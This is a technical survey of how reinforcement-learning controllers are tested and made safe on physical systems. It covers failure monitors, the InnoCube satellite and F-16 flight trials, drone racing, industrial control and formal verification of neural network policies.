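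*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors of unfamiliar conditions in six simulated environments, with ten frozen policies in each. It set nearly all the thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps would trigger an alarm, which is 2.5 false alarms a second at 50 checks a second. The best detector took an average of 11.1 steps to detect a change. If a step lasts 20 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels almost 7 metres during that delay.

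Even this delay makes the detector look somewhat faster than it is, because some of the early warnings may be false alarms that happened to follow the change. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of steps, one would occur after about 20 steps on average, whether or not anything had changed. To catch 95% of the changed steps, the best detector would have to flag 12.8% of normal steps, which is more than six false alarms a second.

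Averaging the score over several steps makes detection more reliable but slower. For changes of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each score alone raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. False alarms from an averaged score tend to come in clusters, so they cause fewer separate interruptions than the same number of scattered alarms would.

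The monitor also has to keep up with the controller. The best detector took 1.7 microseconds per step. Another, which calculates many statistics for each measurement, took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, so in some environments it would not finish within a 20-millisecond control period.

The main comparison probably makes detection look easier than it is. Three of its four kinds of change altered only the recorded observations, which is the type of change that detectors handle best. The fourth, a stuck actuator, affected the machine while it was running.

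### Predicting failure

Some monitors try to predict failure directly, because an unfamiliar condition may be harmless and a policy can fail in a familiar one. *SMARLA* (2023) uses the policy's Q-values, which estimate the reward that each action will lead to. A separate model learns from past episodes which patterns of Q-values tend to precede a safety violation. In three simulated tasks, it made accurate predictions well before the violations occurred. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, compares alarm thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The monitor can apply them to the predicted probability of a violation or to either end of its confidence interval. Using the upper end gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

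Combining two monitors also changes the balance between false alarms and missed failures. Suppose each has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 95% of failures, and their errors are independent. If either monitor can trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate is about 2% and the pair detects 99.75% of failures. If both must detect a failure to trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.01%, but the pair detects only about 90% of failures.

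*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested a failure monitor on generative robot policies, which usually learn from demonstrations. The monitor used two scores, one for how unfamiliar the observation was and one for how uncertain the policy was about its actions. When both scores had to exceed their thresholds to raise an alarm, the monitor predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. The paper recommends letting either score raise an alarm, which is the more sensitive rule, where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

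Failure predictors depend on how researchers label their training data. *ReAP* (2026) uses camera images and the robot's planned actions to estimate the risk of failure a short time ahead. In its training data, every moment of a successful run has a risk of 0, while the risk in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. People don't have to mark when each failure began, but the halfway point of a failed run always gets a risk of 0.5, even if the robot made its fatal mistake much earlier or later.

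Some monitors detect failures only as they happen. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents one called Sentinel, which checks for erratic actions and for a lack of progress on the task. Detection at that point may be soon enough for a robot arm that has stopped making progress, but not for a car about to leave its lane.

### Changes that nobody tried

All these tests cover only the changes that someone thought of and could simulate. In their larger comparison, Mittag and colleagues considered 54 combinations of environment and change, but excluded 15 because they could not vary the severity in a controlled way. They excluded delayed observations in four of the six environments because a longer delay sometimes had a smaller measured effect. For the running robots, this is probably because their gait repeats. The main results therefore omit delay, one of the most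 important faults for a real-time controller.

Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that occur only when several conditions change together. The underwater vehicle's LQI controller handled noise and a disturbance, but became unstable when the researchers added a larger turn, rudder limits and an unexpected lag. Testing every combination of ten properties with three possible values each would require 59,049 tests, or about 59 million episodes if each test ran for 1,000 episodes.

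A search program can look for failures more efficiently than random testing. STARLA, which Zolfagharian also describes, repeatedly selects and recombines the episodes that came closest to failure. However, it can find only failures that the simulator can produce. For example, it can't test how a policy drives on ice if the simulator has no ice.

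## Trials and deployments on physical systems

In a physical trial, delays and faults come from the hardware instead of being programmed, and people are usually ready to take over. One of the best-documented trials took place on a small satellite in late 2025, and the team published its telemetry and results.

### A learned controller in orbit

The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. On 30 October 2025, a learned controller turned it to a chosen attitude (the direction a spacecraft faces). In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project, HOPAS, was intended to let a learned controller adjust a conventional one on the European satellite OPS-SAT, but its full AI control loop ran only in simulation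 and on the ground.

InnoCube turns with three reaction wheels, one for each axis. When a motor spins a wheel faster in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Once a second, the policy takes 39 numbers as input and outputs a torque for each wheel. The inputs include the attitude error, rotation rate, wheel speeds and magnetic field for the current and previous second, as well as the last wheel command. Together, these give the policy information about how the satellite responded to that command, so the input resembles state augmentation with a very short history.

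The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the satellite's 40-megahertz processor computes an action in about 38 milliseconds. This is a measured time, not a guaranteed bound like the one Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues calculated for their satellite. But the control period is long enough that a computation would miss its deadline only if it took 26 times as long as usual.

Djebko and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, in two stages. In the first, the network that controls the satellite's wheels learned to reach random target attitudes. A second network learned to control the magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field and can slow the wheels down. In the second stage, the wheel network trained for another billion simulated steps, under safety limits that the satellite's operators had tightened after launch. At one step a second,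 that is almost 32 years of simulated flight.

The reward rose sharply once the attitude error fell below about 1°. The policy also earned reward for reducing the error and lost reward for increasing it. In the second stage, the team added penalties for turning faster than 10° a second and for abrupt changes in the control commands.

Throughout, the simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis, although later estimates changed the original figures by at most 2.5%. To model sensor noise, the team recorded gyroscopes and magnetometers in a cooled vacuum chamber and then made the noise 20% larger. InnoCube is unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field tends to turn it like a compass needle. The magnetorquers cancel most of this effect, and in the second stage the simulator added errors of up to 25% on each axis to that correction.

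The policy that flew on 30 October had completed only the first stage, so it had never trained under the operators' limits. The satellite's software cut off any command that exceeded them. The policy brought all three axes within 1° of the target in 114 seconds and kept them there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording, with a maximum error of 0.66°.

### Comparison with the satellite's own controller

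In December the team tested the fully trained policy against InnoCube's standard proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which responds to the attitude error and the rotation rate. Each controller flew two programmes. One consisted of a turn from the satellite's existing attitude, followed by six identical turns of 120°. The other consisted of six different turns. A turn counted as settled when the error on every axis stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds.

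| Result | Learned controller | PD controller |
|---|---|---|
| First programme: turns that settled | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| First programme: largest error after settling | 0.91° | 2.58° |
| Second programme: turns that settled | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Second programme: largest error after settling | 0.88° | 5.62° |

Some of the PD controller's largest errors occurred on turns that settled only after the team relaxed the limit to 1.8° in the first programme and 2.0° in the second.

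The comparison is weak evidence about classical control in general. InnoCube's original mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17° at best, so the engineers who tuned the PD controller by hand had no reason to aim for 1°. Djebko and colleagues present the PD controller as a reference, not a competitor, and note that it moved the satellite more smoothly than the learned controller, which tended to give more aggressive commands.

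The errors in the table are relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team relied on gyroscope readings, as Loettgen and colleagues did in simulation. Before most turns, the operators set the attitude estimate to a chosen starting value and then commanded the target. The recorded error would not include gyroscope drift, so the test measured how well the policy controlled the satellite, but not the satellite's true pointing accuracy.

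Even with 13 successes in 13 turns, the true failure rate could still be about one in five, at the 95% confidence level.

### What the simulator had left out

The learned controller was about as accurate in orbit as in simulation, but slower to settle. In the first programme, it took an average of 66 seconds in orbit and 34 seconds in a simulation of the same turns. Djebko and colleagues found several differences between the simulated satellite and the real one.

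- After being switched on, each wheel could ignore commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. One wheel might start at once while the other two waited.
- At speeds between −350 and 350 revolutions a minute, the wheels were unreliable. They sometimes failed to respond for several seconds and then changed speed suddenly.
- The measured wheel speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute when the wheel itself had not changed speed.
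- The satellite could use only one of its two sets of magnetorquers to cancel its magnetism, because the operators considered it unsafe to run both at once.

A dead time of 20 seconds delays the actuator by 20 control periods, and the policy had not trained with this delay. On 13 December, all three wheels started late and at different times while the satellite was turning at about 6° a second. The satellite still settled within 58 seconds. On 8 December, one wheel twice did not respond to the policy's commands near zero speed, and settling took 132 seconds.

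Such delays are relatively easy for a satellite to tolerate because disturbances in orbit are weak and the satellite's motion is predictable. Theory predicts little loss from acting late under these conditions. InnoCube also had nothing to hit, whereas a good policy would not prevent a crash if a car did not respond to steering commands for 20 seconds.

The team had known about the unreliable speed range before launch. The magnetorquer network was supposed to keep the wheels out of that range, but doing so takes more than 2,000 seconds, and the early tests had to fit into radio contacts of about 12 minutes. The team therefore flew the wheel network alone. It also chose not to correct the simulator afterwards, to see whether the policy could cope with conditions the simulator had missed.

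### The satellite's safeguards

A separate program, the Safety Cage, ran alongside the policy. It capped the torque and speed of the wheels and compared the telemetry with limits that the operators could change by radio. If the satellite turned faster than 20° a second on any axis, the Safety Cage would disable the policy and stop all commands to the actuators until an operator reset the system. It never had to do so in the experiments that Djebko and colleagues describe.

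Stopping all commands is a safe fallback on InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all four long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. Most fast machines cannot go without commands as safely. The Safety Cage remained largely untested in orbit because no limit was crossed.

The operators limited unsupervised experiments to 15 minutes each for reasons of safety and power. Djebko and colleagues describe 16 turns by the learned controller over five sessions, so the published record covers at most a little over an hour of flight, or about 4,000 decisions at one action a second.

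The University of Würzburg's test showed that a policy can move from a simulator to a real satellite without further training and tolerate several hardware faults that its designers had not modelled. The university's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) claims that the team has shown AI can be "reliably applied in safety-critical space missions", but an hour of successful turns is too little evidence for that.

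### AI agents in fighter aircraft

A fighter aircraft leaves much less time to recover from a late or mistaken action. Since 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have let AI agents fly modified F-16s. Most of the flights used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat test aircraft that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft.

The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not describe.

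In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but did not need to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the programme manager refused to say who won, because the results were classified.

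At least some of these agents were trained by reinforcement learning. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes agents training in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes training by reward, and reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure and that the developers added one before the live flights. Without that rule, an agent could have won a simulated fight with a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft.

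Shield AI is more open than the government agencies about what changed after the flights began. Pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, so engineers added a closing-speed limit to its training. This made later tests safer and the shooting more precise, but the company gives no figures for either. Before flying, an agent had to meet a standard that included winning more than 90% of its offensive matches and losing fewer than 10% of its defensive ones, but these thresholds don't measure performance in the air.

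Rapid changes like this make it harder to use the flights as evidence of dependability. Kohler reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that all 21 flights took place before the dogfights. On either account, the 21 flights did not all test the same controller, and a safe flight with one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

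### Missiles, infrared data and a standard F-16

In later tests, AI agents had other tasks. The developers and the Air Force do not say in their accounts whether these agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so the flights are weaker evidence about learned controllers than the dogfights.

In autumn 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin tested agents that tried to evade simulated missiles, in a project named Have Remy. Aerospace America describes how each trial worked:

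1. The crew took off manually and chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet computer.
2. The agent took control of the X-62A and responded to a missile that existed only in software.
3. The crew took over again when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits.

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and put them through increasingly realistic simulators. At least five reached the final phase, which consisted of about six flights. Screening agents this way is sensible when choosing an aircraft's controller, but it meant that the flights tested only the best performers.

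The agents mostly flew as the crew expected, but one banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, so the crew floated out of their seats. The manoeuvre was uncomfortable but could have been effective against a missile, which shows why a safety pilot may struggle to tell an unusual tactic from a fault.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer", but gives no success rate. Participants told Aerospace America that the aim was not to evade every missile, because some scenarios made that impossible. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* says that the agents pulled almost 6 g, close to the aircraft's limit, and that no test point required a pilot to intervene. The planned handovers at the end of each trial evidently don't count as interventions. The procedure also required the crew to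 take over if an agent exceeded a safety limit. If that happened, the count would depend on whether the team classified the handover as an intervention.

The engineers could update an agent within hours of a flight. According to The Aviationist (2026), it is unclear whether the flights alternated with further training or all followed a single round of it. This matters because more than 100 test points from one agent would be much stronger evidence than a few from each of many versions.

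Until 2026, the X-62A also lacked input from real-world sensors, which any operational controller needs. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted this gap and the absence of uncooperative opponents. The HAVE HEAT programme addressed the sensor gap in April 2026, when an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and an AI agent used the live data to steer towards it. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) both report 27 intercepts in eight flights. Neither gives the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

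Infrared tracking adds sensor delay and noise that simulated target data may lack, so it tests the whole control loop more realistically. But Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* does not report how old the sensor data was when the agent used it, or what the agent did if the sensor lost the target.

The newest aircraft come from VENOM, a joint DARPA and Air Force programme that converts standard F-16s for AI control. The converted aircraft first flew in June 2026, and an AI agent first controlled one in flight in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The agents can command the control surfaces and the thrust (U.S. Air Force, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can flip a switch to take back control (DARPA, 2026).

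| Test | What the agent did | Published performance |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Flew against simulated opponents | No major problems; unspecified differences from simulation |
| X-62A, 2023 | Fought mock dogfights with human pilots | No use of the safety switch in the dogfights; results classified |
| X-62A, autumn 2025 | Evaded simulated missiles | More than 100 test points; no success rate |
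| X-62A, April 2026 | Intercepted a T-38 using live infrared data | 27 intercepts; number of attempts not given |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Controlled the aircraft in flight | No figures |

DARPA's and the Air Force's announcements of the VENOM flights do not include the control period, latency, hours of AI control or number of takeovers. DARPA's programme manager said that many hard questions remain about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

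### The limits of a safety pilot

In all these flights, the main fallback was a person, which works only if that person has enough time to act. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the conditions for stopping a fight. An aircraft diving straight down at 300 metres a second would take about ten seconds to fall 10,000 feet, which gives an alert pilot a fair chance. But two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds, and in that time the pilot would have to notice the problem, decide to act and turn the aircraft.

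Automatic limits can act faster. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a September 2024 test of such limits on the X-62A. The system changed the pilot's pitch and roll commands when they would have taken the aircraft past a set limit. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. But a human was flying, so the test did not show how the system would interact with a learned controller. In April 2026, the Air Force tested safety rules with an autonomous agent installed on the X-62A, but Ryan gives no results for those rules.

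When the Air Force Secretary rode in the AI-controlled X-62A in May 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported plans for more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, the first to operate by 2028. Those aircraft would have no pilot on board to take over from the AI, so they would need a different fallback. Flights in which a safety pilot was present but never intervened are useful evidence about the AI, but they do not test whatever replaces the pilot.

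### Drone racing

Drone races provide a public count of failures, which is rare in this field. The drones are small and cheap, so a crash does little harm and researchers can fly them close to their limits.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions. The team trained Swift's policy in simulation and used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors, and it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots.

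Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It lost four because it collided with its opponent, four because it hit a gate and only two because it was slower. Swift raced at the level of world champions but was not highly reliable, since it crashed in about a third of its races. That crash rate can be acceptable in drone racing, where a slower flight would also lose. Human pilots sometimes carried on after hitting something, but Swift had not been trained to recover and had no fallback after a crash.

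By April 2025, autonomous drones were beating people in formal competitions. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that used only onboard sensors to win the time trial for AI teams and the knockout races against human pilots. The indoor course was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The drone could fly a known course but had no means of avoiding collisions with other drones, so it came third in a race among four AI drones.

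*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, October 2026) reported that an autonomous drone had won a major race against three former human world champions. Drones are now fast enough to beat the best pilots, but one win doesn't show how reliably they finish races. To estimate that, we would need the organisers to publish the result of every start, including practice runs and races that ended in a crash.

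### Plasma, cooling and chemical plants

The time available for each action varies widely between industrial uses. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a learned controller had shaped the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot gas with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. The controller adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, which left 0.1 milliseconds for each action. It had trained entirely in simulation. A conventional controller formed each plasma before the learned one took over.

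The plasmas in this machine last a few seconds at most, so researchers can inspect the results after each one and decide whether to continue. A power station would have to keep its plasma stable for far longer. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work together on AI control for SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction.

In 2018 Google announced that AI was directly controlling the cooling of several of its data centres, after an earlier version had only advised operators. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings that met its safety constraints. The plant's ordinary control system checked these settings before applying them, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. In 2022 DeepMind, Google and the manufacturer Trane reported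 that reinforcement learning had saved about 9% and 13% of energy in live trials at two other facilities. Energy savings, like average rewards, do not measure how often people or the conventional controller had to take over.

A longer continuous run took place in the chemical industry. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, and the chemicals company JSR announced in March 2022 that reinforcement learning had controlled the distillation process at a plant for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use in 2023. However, Yokogawa's algorithm represents its policy with simpler mathematical functions, known as kernels, rather than a deep neural network. The run is therefore better evidence for using reinforcement learning in a slow process than for using deep networks.

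Long operating records from slow plants provide little evidence about late actions, because a computation that takes an extra second hardly matters if the next decision is due in five minutes. Slow loops also produce fewer decisions than their hours of operation suggest. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions in a year, which the plasma controller makes in less than 11 seconds. However, a year in a cooling plant tests a controller under summer heat, equipment wear and maintenance, which a few seconds of plasma control cannot do.

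### Incident records

Few public records trace an accident to a learned controller. The detailed accounts of these trials come mainly from the organisations that built or ran the systems, and none is an independent accident investigation. The absence of accident reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. A developer may have prevented accidents through careful supervision, or may have stopped a trial without publishing why.

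Even with an incident report, the cause of a failure can be hard to establish. If a drone hits a gate, the policy may have chosen a bad action, the gate's position may have been estimated wrongly from the camera images, or a good command may have reached the motors too late. An investigator would need time-stamped records of the policy's observations, its commands and the actuators' responses. The investigator would also need a record of the software version, because engineers may have changed the policy since the previous flight.

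The InnoCube tests show how such records help researchers diagnose faults. In one test, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions a minute, but the records showed no change in the satellite's attitude, so Djebko and colleagues attributed the jump to a measurement error. They traced the slow turn on 8 December to a wheel that had not responded to its commands, and other researchers can check this in the published data. However, the telemetry contains only one sample every two seconds, while the policy acts every second, so half of the policy's decisions are missing.

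## Mathematical proofs about trained policies

A search program such as STARLA can find failures, but it cannot prove that there are none. Formal verification can prove that a network has no failures within a stated set of inputs. The proof uses only the trained network's parameters and does not depend on the training method, so this section includes some results from networks trained without reinforcement learning.

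### Proofs about a single decision

The simplest proofs cover one decision at a time. Given a policy f, a set X of possible inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, the verifier determines whether any input x in X leads to an output f(x) in U.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can move forward, left or right and has an obstacle directly ahead. The set X contains every sensor reading that a limited amount of noise could produce in that position. The set U contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score. If no input in X leads to an output in U, the robot will never choose to drive into the obstacle from that position.

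Many policies use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes linear, and the solver can quickly check it for unsafe outputs. An exact search works through these on-off patterns until it finds an unsafe input or rules out every pattern. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so solvers try to rule out many at once.

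No known method avoids this growth in every case, because the exact problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems made by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the second output is positive whenever any input lies strictly between the two. The formula has a solution exactly when some combination of input values makes the first output at least 1 and the second output at most 0. A verifier that always answered quickly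 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The worst cases may be rare in practice, since four tools solved all 100 of these problems, with formulas of up to 100 variables.

### Bounding the outputs

A verifier can often avoid the full search by calculating limits that the outputs cannot exceed. Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the policy can produce and usually some that it cannot. What the verifier can conclude depends on how this set relates to U:

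- If the two sets do not overlap, the policy is safe for every input in X.
- If the over-approximation lies entirely inside U, every input in X is unsafe.
- If they overlap only partly, the verifier has proved nothing, because the policy may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

For example, take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output, y, is the distance between the two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible y is 0.2. Suppose any y above 0.3 is unsafe.

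The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each term is at most 0.2 and the interval bound on y is 0.4. This bound is too high because the verifier bounds the two terms separately, without using the fact that they can't both be positive. The range from 0 to 0.4 overlaps the unsafe set, so the result is inconclusive.

Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the inputs into smaller sets and bounding each one. Here the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 0.5.

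| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | First term at most | Second term at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both halves have a bound of 0.3, which proves that y never exceeds 0.3. Splitting x₂ at 0.5 as well gives four squares, each with a bound of 0.2, the true maximum. But splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of HighwayEnv's 25 default inputs would produce more than 33 million boxes.

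Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds each neuron between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.1. If z stands for x₁ − x₂, the two terms in the example are at most 0.5z + 0.1 and −0.5z + 0.1. The z terms cancel, so the bound on y is 0.2 without any splitting. Where the lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

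### What verifiers can prove in practice

The 2026 competition compared 13 tools. One benchmark uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It has 186 queries, each checking whether a network satisfies a given property. When researchers first ran these queries, the answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 queries.

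The size of a network alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It settled only 38 of 60 queries in another set of image problems, whose proposer had deliberately included cases that it had previously failed to finish.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones from α,β-CROWN, and 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The incorrect results include refutations without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. The organisers want to eventually require tools to output their proofs so that other programs can check them.

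Rounding can make an answer ambiguous, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while the computer running the policy rounds its results. In a set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while two other tools each refuted 17, so at least one query received opposite answers. No tool lost points, as the scoring rules allow such a conflict when a counterexample is valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A designer can guard against such cases by proving the property with a margin larger than the rounding error.

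### Following the closed loop over time

Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass these checks at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up. A proof about the closed loop therefore has to include a model of the machine. Reachability analysis does this as follows:

1. It starts with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. It bounds the policy's actions for all the states in the box.
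3. It uses the model to bound where those actions could take the machine by the next control step, and which states it could pass through on the way.
4. It encloses the result in one or more new boxes and repeats the process.

If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the steps covered. The proof extends to unlimited time if every state reachable at one step was already reachable at the step before, because the machine can then never reach a new state.

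Each box also contains states the machine can't reach, and the next step has to treat them as reachable, so the overestimate can grow at each step. Suppose the possible positions form a square, and the motion turns this square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. After ten such turns, with a new box each time, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set of positions.

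In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) reduce this growth by tracking how the state variables depend on one another. Their program took 0.2 seconds to bound the motion of six linked drones with 72 state variables over 100 steps of 20 milliseconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges in 100,000 sampled runs. Some of the extra width may cover extreme states that the drones can reach but the sampling missed.

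The bounds were looser for a simulated ten-joint arm with 40 state variables. Over one second, the bounds on the position of the arm's tip along one axis were 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range. Splitting the starting states into 512 parts reduced this to 1.53 times but increased the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Long horizons remain difficult. Shen and Chou also tested a neural controller for a single drone, which they had trained to imitate an existing controller. At the longest horizon, the median volume of the reachable set was 18.6 times the sampled volume without splitting and 6.2 times with it. These medians exclude runs in which the bounds became infinite (42% of runs without splitting and 24% with it).

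### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the machine for many steps. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, rather like its energy, which is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the state that follows x in the closed loop, the verifier has to prove that

V(g(x)) < V(x)

for every state x in a region, except the target itself. As long as the machine stays in the region, V keeps falling and the machine settles at the target. To make sure that it stays, the designer chooses a level c such that every state with V(x) ≤ c lies inside the region. A machine that starts below this level can never rise above it.

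Suppose a car is x centimetres from the centre of its lane, and each steering command moves it back by 1.5x, so that it overshoots to −0.5x. The function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value at every step, so the condition holds and the car settles in the centre.

For a neural network, the verifier combines the policy, the plant model and V into a single function, then bounds that function as it would bound a network. The states closest to the target need separate treatment, because both sides of the inequality approach 0 there. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, while *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a separate linear calculation for a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. This system has only three state variables, and a solver called dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions over a whole region of states.

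The 2026 competition included 80 Lyapunov queries about a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12, while the next best tool settled nine.

A barrier certificate defines a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. The verifier proves that the machine cannot leave this set in one step, so it can never leave. In the competition, three tools settled all 12 queries about certificates of this kind, proving six and refuting six. The control tasks had two to six state variables.

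Designers often train the certificate as another neural network, so a failed proof may mean that the certificate is wrong rather than the policy. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a certificate to be valid. A certificate that violates this condition is invalid, whereas a failed bound calculation may not show whether the certificate is valid.

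### Repairing a policy after a failed proof

An unsafe policy is hard to fix by retraining, which changes the whole network and can introduce new failures. Blocking the last action before an accident may not help either, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents ReachECO, a program that uses a failed safety proof to find an earlier action to change.

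The policies it repairs consist mainly of small lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons. Each policy divides the possible states into cells and assigns one action to each cell. The verifier therefore knows the exact action for every state, and a repair can change one cell without affecting the others. The repair works like this:

1. ReachECO follows the reachable boxes forward until the policy's action in some box could lead to an unsafe state, or to a state from which it already knows that an accident is unavoidable.
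2. It looks for a different action that would keep the machine safe from that box.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows the machine to stay safe for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds a solution or reaches the start.
4. It combines the changes so that each cell still has only one action, patches the policy and resumes the proof from the earliest step affected.

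The patch resembles a shield built into the policy. ReachECO may also stop without an answer, but any policy it returns comes with a proof.

| Task | Policies with a proof at the end | Time for repair and proof | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | 19 seconds on average | about 13% |
| Docking | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | 39 |

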